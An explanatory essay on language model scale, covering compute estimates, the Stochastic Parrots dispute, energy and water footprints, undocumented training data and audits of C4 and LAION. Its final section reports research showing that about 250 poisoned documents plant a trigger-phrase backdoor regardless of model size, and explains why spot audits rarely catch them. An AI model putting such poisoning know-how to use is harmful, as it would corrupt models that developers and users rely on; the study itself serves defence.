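# Model Scale as a Source of Harm and as the Driver of General Capability

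## What scale means and how the dispute began

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, mostly from the web, adjusting it until it predicts the next word well. People can then use it to answer questions, translate, write code and do much else. Developers have built these models at ever greater scale since about 2018, and since 2020 observers have interpreted that growth in two ways. Proponents of the scale critique argue that the pursuit of ever larger models does harm in itself, whatever the models can do. They object to the energy it takes, the undocumented training text, the neglect of most of the world's languages, and the power it gives a few rich companies. Others argue that size gives the models general ability, and so possibly makes them dangerous. Their view rests on the scaling hypothesis, the claim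 that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when developers train them at sufficient scale on varied data.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

*Stochastic Parrots*, a magazine article for lay readers by Sánchez García and Gasser, illustrates text prediction using the English Bible as the only source of text. Seventy-five different words follow the phrase "In the" there, and the most common is "day". A program can write biblical-sounding text by picking one of the seventy-five at random, with better odds for the common ones, and then repeating the step for the next word. This requires only a table of counts. A modern language model instead uses a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units that can take account of thousands of preceding words.

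The **parameters** are the adjustable numbers in the network that determine the probability it gives each possible next word. In training, the program predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the actual word, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across the whole body of text.

Developers count that text in **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

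**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan's group, at the company OpenAI, used "scale" for all three quantities together: the number of parameters N, the amount of data D and the compute C. A simple rule connects them:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the network processes a token, each of its N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

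OpenAI's GPT-3, the model that set off the dispute, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10²³ operations because it uses a slightly more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. A machine performing a million billion operations every second would need about ten years to perform them. The rule is an approximation that leaves out the operations the network uses to relate the tokens in a passage to one another, which the paper puts at typically under 10% of the total.

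**Inference** means running the finished model to answer requests. It needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token, or 350 billion for GPT-3. Inference therefore uses more compute than training once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it trained on, which for GPT-3 means 900 billion. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the founding text of the scale critique, that in commercial use inference might require far more resources than training in the long run.

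Researchers still use the rule. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to both the main training run and the fine-tuning that follows. But mixture-of-experts models have become a more important complication. They use only some of their parameters on any given token, and only those active parameters count towards N. The estimates in *ÜberWeb* (2026) include Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. Using the total in the formula would overstate its training compute about thirtyfold.

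Parameter counts can also mislead in the other direction. Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3, the model that alarmed people in 2020. But the same estimates put its training compute at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3's, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens. Anyone who claims that bigger models do harm, or that they are more capable, therefore needs to specify which quantity has grown.

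### The growth that prompted the dispute

In 2020, attention focused on parameter counts. Bender and her co-authors listed recent models with the parameter count and training text size of each. A selection from their list follows.

| Year listed | Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT | 340 million | 16 GB |
| 2019 | MegatronLM | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | T5-11B | 11 billion | 745 GB |
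| 2020 | T-NLG | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| 2021 | Switch-C | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

Google's Switch-C has about 4,600 times as many parameters as BERT, an earlier Google model used in the company's search engine, and was trained on about 47 times as much text. The parameter ratio somewhat overstates the growth in scale because Switch-C is a mixture-of-experts model. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) found that such models have many more parameters but need much less computation than their size suggests. GPT-3 is a fairer comparison with BERT because it uses all its parameters on every token, and it is still more than 500 times larger than BERT.

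In the same years, some researchers were making models smaller, such as DistilBERT, a reduced version of BERT with 66 million parameters. Such work did little to reassure Bender and colleagues, because the smaller models still depended on large amounts of data and computing power.

### Two founding texts

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thought the research community was missing its importance and explained why in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). GPT-3 was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, although nobody had designed it to do so. Branwen argued that such abilities come from scale. On this view, once researchers have a network design that scales well, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way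 to do well on all the data and tasks. Branwen estimated that GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million to train, and anticipated models a hundred or a thousand times larger.

The other text began that September with a private message on Twitter. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, asked Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. (KVIA's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry* prints the message.) Bender had not, and the two decided to write something together. According to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), Gebru and Mitchell had learned that month that forty Google employees had met to discuss the technology's future without inviting their team.

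Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more Google colleagues. Bender recalls in her lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022) that the seven pooled what they knew and met a conference deadline of 7 October. They wrote a survey and position paper with no new data or experiments. The draft that reporters saw cited 128 works, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

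"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that researchers racing to build ever larger language models should first weigh the drawbacks. These models use energy and money, train on collections of text too large for anyone to document, draw research effort away from other approaches, and produce fluent output that readers mistake for the words of an accountable person. Because the people who benefit least often suffer the most harm, the paper urges the field to work on methods that don't need endless data. It calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" because the model strings words together by probability without any reference to meaning.

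### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

Both women had left Google by the time the paper appeared. In late November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google explained who had reviewed the work and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a transition period. Google rejected the offer on 2 December and ended her employment immediately.

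Gebru says Google fired her. She told NPR (2020) that the company was saying she had resigned, "but I obviously didn't." In an email to colleagues, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints in full, she wrote that she was ordered to retract her paper with no chance to discuss it. The objections were in a confidential document that her manager could only read aloud to her. She blamed racism, sexism and censorship.

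Google said Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google requires two weeks for review. He also wrote that they had ignored newer work on making large models more efficient and less biased, and that Google accepted her decision to leave. In a letter covered by VentureBeat (2020), Google employees disputed his account of the review. They wrote that a subject expert and Gebru's own manager had approved the paper, and that nearly thirty colleagues had assessed it.

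The two sides largely agree that Gebru set conditions for staying, but they disagree over whether her conditional offer to leave later counted as an immediate resignation. The conference accepted the paper on 22 December. Bender points out that the main reviews were complete before the story reached the press, while the authors were still anonymous to the reviewers. This is evidence against the idea that the work was unfit to publish, but it doesn't resolve Dean's narrower complaint about efficiency, which affects how far readers can rely on the paper's energy figures.

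Mitchell had run a script over her corporate email to collect notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January and dismissed her on 19 February 2021. In a statement to Axios, reported in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

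The paper came out in March 2021 under four names. Google had not allowed its employees to sign it, so Mitchell, who still worked there when the final version was due, appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The controversy made the paper, a literature survey, famous, but it doesn't show whether the survey was right.

### Where the two theses meet

Bender and her co-authors focus on the harms of scaling and who bears them, while Branwen focuses on the capabilities it produces. Both views can be true of the same model, which might use a great deal of energy, learn from text that nobody has examined, and still owe its general ability to its size.

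Each side also accepts much of the other's case. Bender's group acknowledge that models built on the Transformer, the network design behind every model in the table above, have kept improving as they grew, and they expect the models to keep growing for as long as size brings improvement. Branwen calls GPT-3 extraordinarily expensive by the standards of machine learning, but considers the expense small compared with what governments and large scientific projects routinely spend, and puts its electricity use at 0.4 kilowatt-hours per hundred pages of output. New measurements of energy use are therefore not evidence against the scaling hypothesis, nor do new abilities show that the critics were wrong about energy or data.

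The two sides disagree directly over whether larger models come closer to understanding language. Bender and her co-authors write that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on tests of it, because the training text contains only the form of language, not its meaning. They doubt that working to beat such tests brings the field closer to machines that understand. Branwen holds that each improvement in prediction requires a model to capture more of what the text is about, and that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction."

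Branwen's claim is about a limit that GPT-3 was well short of. The essay puts human readers' error at about 0.7 bits per character of English, and the models' error more than 0.4 bits higher. Both camps could thus agree that GPT-3 made foolish mistakes but disagree about whether more scale removes the cause.

Bender's group argues that scaling diverts research effort from other work. That objection weakens if larger models do come closer to understanding, because the effort spent on them would have contributed to that goal. The group's objections about energy, undocumented text and the cost of entering the field would stand either way.

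## Energy, carbon and water

Bender and colleagues put environmental impact first among their objections to scale. Measurements can settle this objection better than the others, but companies publish few of them. A language model's footprint consists mainly of the electricity used for training, the electricity used for inference, the emissions from manufacturing chips, and the water that many data centres evaporate for cooling.

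### How to calculate a footprint

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, by David Patterson and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, gives two formulas for the electricity:

Energy (kWh) = hours × processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1,000

Emissions (tonnes) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO₂e per kWh) ÷ 1,000

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the energy a data centre draws divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Most of the extra energy is used for cooling. The American average PUE was 1.59 in 2020, while Google's data centres were at about 1.1. CO₂e expresses emissions of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

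For GPT-3, Patterson's group assumed 10,000 processors running for 14.8 days, or about 355 hours, at 330 watts each and a PUE of 1.10:

355 × 10,000 × 330 × 1.10 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.29 million kWh

"Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training" estimates that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. At 0.429 kg of CO₂e per kWh, that comes to 552 tonnes of CO₂e. OpenAI supplied the power draw and the processors' speed, but the carbon intensity is the American average because the paper had no figure for the Microsoft data centre where the model was trained.

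To estimate a model's share of manufacturing emissions, researchers divide the emissions from making a machine by the hours it will work in its lifetime, then multiply by the hours the model used it. To estimate the water used for cooling, they multiply the computers' energy use by the litres of water the data centre evaporates per kWh.

### One architecture search and its correction

Bender's group took their main figures from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). That paper measured the power draw of several language models by running each for up to a day, then multiplied it by the training times that the models' developers had reported. It assumed a PUE of 1.58 and average US emissions per kilowatt-hour. Training a Transformer with 213 million parameters emitted an estimated 192 pounds (87 kg) of CO₂e.

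"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" (2019) gave its highest emissions estimate, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, for a neural architecture search by a Google team. In such a search, a program trains thousands of trial networks to find a better design. The estimate is about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. The search cost at least $150,000 in computing and raised a translation score by 0.1 on the BLEU scale, which compares a program's translations with human ones.

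Bender and colleagues quote both numbers and compare the 284 tonnes with the roughly 5 tonnes that an average person causes in a year. They mistakenly write that Strubell's group trained this model. The group worked from the number of training steps in the Google team's paper. The two numbers are also for different hardware. The 284 tonnes is for graphics processors, on which Strubell's group estimated that training would cost $0.9 million to $3.2 million. The $150,000 is for Google's own chips, whose power draw Strubell's group didn't know.

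Patterson's group included members of the team that had run the search, as well as Jeff Dean, who had complained that the draft of "Stochastic Parrots" ignored work on efficiency. In April 2021, a month after that paper came out, the group put the search's real emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than Strubell's group had estimated. Most of the gap arose because Strubell's group had wrongly assumed that the search trained full-sized models, when it had used a smaller network and processed an eighth as much text at each step. Correcting this alone lowers the estimate to about 15 tonnes.

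The remaining factor of nearly five comes from Google's more efficient chips and data centre. Strubell's group set out to estimate the emissions on typical hardware in a typical American data centre, so I don't count that part as their error.

The correction does not change the upward trend in training emissions. By the same paper's figures, training GPT-3 emitted nearly twice the mistaken 284 tonnes. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), including Strubell, agree that journalists wrongly applied the "five cars" figure to AI training in general, because developers run such searches rarely and reuse the results. But they add that training today's language models typically emits more than that figure. Google reported 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for the Llama 3 family, about forty times the disputed estimate.

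Bender's group also made an argument about justice that doesn't depend on the 284-tonne figure. They asked whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, or the 800,000 people hit by floods in Sudan, to suffer environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Patterson's group answered with GShard, a Google model that translates 100 languages into English. Its training emitted 4.3 tonnes, and translation improved most for the languages with the least training text. GShard is a good counterexample to the idea that scale serves only English speakers, but it is a weaker defense of models like GPT-3, whose training text was 93% English.

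### What training has emitted

One of the most detailed accounts of a model's carbon footprint is for BLOOM, which more than a thousand volunteer and academic researchers built on a French public supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) compares BLOOM with three other models, using some figures inferred from what the developers had published.

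| Model | Parameters | Training energy (MWh) | Carbon intensity (g CO₂e per kWh) | Emissions including PUE (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,287 | 429 | 552 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 1,066 | 330 | 380 |
| OPT | 175 billion | 324 | 231 | 76 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 433 | 57 | 30 |

Three of these models are almost the same size, yet their emissions differ by a factor of eighteen. Most of the gap between GPT-3 and BLOOM comes from their electricity supply. GPT-3 used about three times as much energy, but the carbon intensity assumed for it is seven and a half times that of the French grid, where BLOOM was trained. At GPT-3's assumed carbon intensity, BLOOM would have emitted about 220 tonnes. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gave the same figure for BLOOM because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix, which shows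 how wrong an outside estimate can be.

The 30-tonne figure is also incomplete. Luccioni's group measured the supercomputer with its servers idle and found that running the training code accounted for only 54% of the power. Their total was 50.5 tonnes, including the idle servers, the network, the cooling and 11 tonnes for manufacturing the equipment. Trial runs add more, since the final model caused only 37% of the emissions from the electricity used for the whole project's computing.

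Later models have much larger footprints. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* puts GPT-4's training at about 15,000 tonnes, some 27 times GPT-3's. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports life-cycle totals of 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e and 281,000 cubic metres of water for its Large 2 model. These totals aren't comparable with the table because they include chip manufacture and, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment*, 18 months of use as well as training.

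Few developers disclose their models' energy use or emissions. *Misinformation by Omission* looked at 754 notable models and found that direct reporting of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, 84% of the tokens in May 2025 went through models whose developers had disclosed nothing that could be used to estimate their environmental footprint.

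### From one prompt to a billion

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) published Google's own measurements of inference. They metered the machines that serve its Gemini assistant and divided the energy used by the number of prompts. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less than a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and data-centre overhead used 0.02 Wh each. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh.

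That is far below the roughly 3 Wh that newspapers often give for a ChatGPT request. Luccioni and Gamazaychikov's group traced the 3 Wh to an offhand remark by the chairman of Google's parent company that an AI exchange probably cost ten times as much as a search. Someone then multiplied a 2009 figure for a Google search's energy use by ten.

Google's number has limits too, since it covers only text prompts and leaves out training, users' devices and the wider internet. Because it is a median, the minority of very demanding requests hardly affects it. The carbon figure, 0.03 grams per prompt, is "market-based", meaning Google subtracts the clean electricity it buys under contract, even if the local grid is burning gas at that moment. With the grids' own carbon intensity, which Google also reports, the figure is about 0.09 grams.

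Mistral's carbon figure for a 400-token reply is 1.14 grams, twelve times Google's. Its water figure, 45 millilitres, is more than 170 times Google's 0.26. Mistral counts its suppliers' impacts, while Google counts only the water its data centres evaporate for cooling, so the figures don't show how much more efficient Google is.

At 0.24 Wh each, a billion prompts a day use 240 MWh, so in under six days they use more than the 1,287 MWh it took to train GPT-3. Luccioni and colleagues ran the less popular BLOOM as a public service for 18 days, at about 560 requests an hour and 4 Wh per request. At that rate, BLOOM would take 23 years to use as much energy as its training did. Nvidia estimated in 2019 that inference made up 80–90% of AI computing, whereas Meta attributed only about a third of its AI carbon footprint to inference.

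At Google's median energy use per prompt, a billion prompts a day would use 88 gigawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, over 5,000 times as much. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But making videos, reasoning at length and acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. A billion daily requests at a thousand times Google's median would use 88 TWh a year, or 18% of what all data centres used in 2025. These heavier uses are therefore a greater concern for AI's energy use than short chats.

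### Whether efficiency lowers the total

Elsworth's group found that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, mostly through better models. Such gains don't necessarily reduce total energy use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines made coal power cheaper, so people found new uses for it and Britain burned more coal. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names two conditions for this effect, an efficiency gain and elastic demand, meaning demand that grows as the price falls. Total use rises only if demand grows by a larger factor than efficiency does. If each task takes a tenth of the energy, for example, people must run more than ten times as many tasks.

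In the 2010s, efficiency gains offset most, but not all, of the growth in demand for computing in data centres, so energy use rose far more slowly than the amount of computing. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* cites research that found computing capacity grew by 550% while energy use rose by 6%. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that workloads rose by 340% and energy use by 20–70%.

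Recent figures look more like the pattern Jevons described for coal, in which total use rose as efficiency improved. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet in 2025 electricity use rose by 17% across all data centres and by 50% in those focused on AI. Together, the two AI figures imply at least fifteen times as much AI work in a year, while the number of active users only tripled. The estimate is rough because companies also train models in the same data centres, but it suggests that the average user is asking for much more.

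A rising total doesn't prove the Jevons effect, however. Usage might have grown because the models became more capable, or because investors paid for new data centres in the hope of later profits. To prove the effect, researchers would have to show that cheaper computation caused enough of the extra use to outweigh the savings. The best direct evidence comes from Meta, which found, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), that efficiency gains encouraged new uses of AI and that its electricity demand for AI kept rising. This is one company's account of its own operations, so it makes the effect plausible for the industry but doesn't measure its size.

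The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. They used about 1.7% in 2025, based on the world total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The IEA projects their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, roughly 2% of emissions from electricity generation. Rules that reward efficiency may do little to limit this growth. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) points out that under European reporting rules an operator can keep expanding while its average power usage effectiveness (PUE) stays flat or improves.

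### Power bills, water and local opposition

Data centres can overwhelm a local grid even if they use only a few per cent of the world's electricity. In Britain, developers have proposed 140 data centres that could together need 50 gigawatts, more than the country's present peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers won't build them all, but grid operators have to plan without knowing which will go ahead.

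Opposition to data centres grew quickly in the United States in 2026. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. New York went furthest. Its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in June, and on 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium. Jackson and Bernard (2026) explain in *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* that the moratorium covers data centres drawing 50 megawatts or more and can last up to a year, while the state writes rules to protect electricity customers, the grid and the environment. According to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, a bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to the governor in early December.

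Data centres can plausibly raise household power bills where the grid is crowded, but they don't do so everywhere. Opponents often say that they raise bills, and Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a campaign guide for local officials, treats this as established, but the IEA is more cautious. Where supply is tight, a large new customer can force the utility to build power stations and lines, and prices may rise for everyone. The same customer can lower prices on a grid with spare capacity, because the fixed costs are spread over more sales. The effect on households also depends on who regulators decide should pay for the new equipment.

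Water use is also a local issue. Lochbuie, Colorado, passed a five-year moratorium on data centres because its water supply depends on mountain snow and an overused river system. Its mayor writes in *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (Jeffrey, 2026) that one large data centre can use as much water as the whole town. Google's figure of five drops per prompt is consistent with this, because its data centres consume 1.15 litres per kWh on average, and at that rate 50 megawatts of computers would evaporate about 1.4 million litres a day. Google says its new sites in water-stressed areas will use air cooling in normal operation, which saves water but generally uses more electricity.

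### Size, volume and place

The rules for compute given earlier make it possible to separate the causes. If N is the number of active parameters, D the training tokens and T the tokens that users later put through the model, then roughly:

Energy ≈ (6ND + 2NT) × energy per operation × PUE

Critics are right that a larger model takes more energy to train and run, other things being equal. Mistral's study found that impact per token is roughly proportional to model size, and general-purpose generative models also tend to use more energy than models built for one task. But the relevant measure of size is the number of parameters active for each token, not the total. Patterson's group estimated that training Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.5 trillion parameters, took 179 MWh, about a seventh of the energy used to train the smaller GPT-3. A ban on high total parameter counts would therefore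 have excluded the model that took less energy to train.

Electricity use is now growing more because of T, since the energy per task is falling while usage is rising steeply. Carbon intensity determines how much CO₂ each kWh causes, and the local grid and water supply determine whether people nearby are harmed. Moving a training run to a cleaner grid can cut its emissions severalfold without changing the model, but it doesn't help a town that is short of water.

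Model size and volume of use aren't fully independent, though. If scale makes models useful for long reasoning and agent work, as the scaling hypothesis implies, then it also helps create the demand that now drives energy use. The critics' concern about size would then apply to total energy use as well as energy per token, and the scaling hypothesis, which their opponents defend, would support it.

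## Training data too large to document

Researchers can roughly estimate a model's electricity use from a few published numbers, but to find out what it learned from, they need to obtain and examine the training text. Bender and colleagues argue that developers collect text faster than anyone can examine it. They call the result **documentation debt**, in which a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards.

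### From collection to accountability

A program can copy a web page much faster than a person can work out who wrote it and whether anything on it is private, false or illegal. C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), the collection of English web text that Google used to train T5, contains 156 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 5,000 years to finish it. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model by current standards, trained on more than 200 times as many tokens.

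Bender's group write that "undocumented training data perpetuates harm without recourse." When nobody has examined the text, the developers can't say what their model learned from. If the model then insults a group of people or repeats someone's address, they don't know which documents caused it or whether removing them would help. The person harmed can't show that the developers knew, or should have known, what was in the data.

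Bender's group proposes budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget can document thoroughly. Suppose a team has a budget B, and each page costs c to collect and d to document. The team can afford at most B ÷ (c + d) pages. Because d is much larger than c, the cost of documentation would determine the size of the corpus. The group would also have the team choose what to include rather than collect everything and try to remove the bad parts later.

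How much the remedy limits dataset size depends on what counts as thorough documentation. If a person has to read every page, it rules out every large language model now in use. If a list of sources and some statistics are enough, a computer can produce most of the documentation, and the limit nearly disappears. Bender et al. point to the way archives collect historical records as a guide to the effort they have in mind. This is closer to the strict reading, but they don't set a standard that a developer could check a dataset against.

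### An audit of C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested in practice the claim that a dataset can be too large to document after it is built. Google had released the scripts for building C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge's group put the finished text online with a search index. They examined where the text came from, what it contained, and what the filters had removed in reducing 1.1 billion web pages to 365 million.

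The largest source turned out to be Google's patent database. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require applications in a language other than English, so some of the text was machine-translated. American military websites contributed 34 million tokens.

The corpus also contained answers to tests that researchers use to measure language models. Dodge's group looked for the reference answers to five tests of text generation and found between 2% and 25% of them in C4, word for word. A model trained on C4 could copy these answers instead of working them out. OpenAI had run into the same problem with GPT-3. A bug in its filter left some test material in the training text, and the company found this only after training. Retraining would have cost too much, so it estimated the effect on the scores instead.

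The most troubling results concern the text that Google's filter removed. The filter discarded any page containing a word from a list of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. Dodge's group sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages by topic and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets assigned the dialects, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a nearly sevenfold difference is hard to explain by labeling errors.

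Dodge's group also tried to trace a model's bias to its training data. They gave a question-answering model built on T5 294,000 questions that each named people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was the bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and to disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in the *New York Times* articles within C4, and there was no gap in those from Al Jazeera. These results are consistent with the model having learned its bias from the text, but Dodge's group describe the link as a correlation. To show a cause, they would have had to change the text and retrain the model.

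The audit supports Bender's group in one respect, because C4 had been used for well over a year, in some of the largest models of the time, before anyone published such basic facts about it. It also counts against them, because a small outside team documented a good deal of the dataset after the fact. But Dodge's group left others to measure the personal information and copyrighted text it expected to find in C4.

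### Hateful and illegal material in LAION

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a larger dataset contains a larger share of harmful material, or only more of it. The study compared two datasets from LAION, a non-profit that publishes lists of links to web images together with their captions. LAION-400M has 400 million image-caption pairs, and LAION-2B-en has more than two billion. The researchers took 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second. They used a program to estimate the probability that each caption was hateful, aggressive or aimed at a particular group, and counted those that scored above 0.5.

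The share rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, or 46 more captions in every 100,000. Birhane's group report a relative increase of nearly 12%, a deliberately cautious figure that compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger one. The central estimates differ by about 15%.

The increase is statistically solid, but the dataset's larger size may not have caused it. LAION keeps a pair only if another program scores the caption as a close enough match for the image, and LAION lowered the required score from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane's group give two possible explanations: this lower threshold, and heavier use of low-quality parts of the web. The effects of size and looser filtering are hard to separate in practice, because a team that wants five times as many pairs has a reason to loosen its filter.

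For some purposes, the number of flagged captions matters more than their share of the dataset. Birhane's group estimate that LAION-400M contains about 1.2 million and LAION-2B-en between 7.9 and 8.6 million. If the larger dataset had the same rate as the smaller one, it would have contained at most 7.1 million. Most of the increase therefore came from the growth in dataset size, and the higher rate added roughly another million.

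Checking all this takes far more resources than assembling it. LAION-2B-en takes up 6.2 terabytes, and Birhane's group, with limited computing resources, could examine only a sample. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) has since provided labels for all of the smaller dataset. It also reports earlier tests of image-recognition models, in which moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B doubled a measure of gender bias. That result contradicts the common belief that more data makes models fairer, although the change of filter affects this comparison too.

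In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory used hashing, which reduces an image to a short code that a computer can compare with the codes of known abuse images. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports "hundreds" of known images, while SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports more than 1,000. The true number is probably higher, because the team checked only part of the dataset and hashing can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued.

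According to 404 Media, LAION's leaders had discussed on a public chat server the possibility that such images were in their data. LAION took its datasets offline, but by then other people had copied the data and trained models on it. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford team wanted everyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024, but this did not affect the copies and models already in circulation.

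A thousand images in five billion is 0.00002%, but a percentage that low is not reassuring for material like this. Removing the images would barely change any measure of LAION-5B's average quality, and a random sample of a million pairs would most likely contain none of them.

### Why a fixed number of poisoned documents matters

The same arithmetic applies to data poisoning, which means deliberately adding material to a training set to change how the finished model behaves. Earlier experiments assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, for example 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are safer, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is more than anyone could plausibly plant.

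Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that this assumption was wrong, at least for simple attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all small models, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the user's text contains a trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was producing harmless gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on models of every size with 250.

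The number of documents the attack needed stayed the same as the corpus grew, and in the 13-billion-parameter model those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the attack had needed 0.1% of the tokens, the attacker would have had to plant about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. Gathering text from more websites also gives an attacker more places to plant documents.

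The inspector's position gets worse at the same time. Suppose a corpus has N documents, k of them poisoned, and an auditor reads n chosen at random. The chance of coming across at least one poisoned document is roughly

1 − e^(−nk/N)

For an even chance of finding a poisoned document, n has to be about 0.69 × N ÷ k. If 250 documents are poisoned, an auditor would have to read about a million documents in a corpus the size of C4, and almost nine million in a corpus of 3.2 billion, which is what a fully open model of 2025 trained on. The auditor would also have to recognise the poisoned document. Spot checks are close to useless here, though they work well for estimating how much of a corpus is spam.

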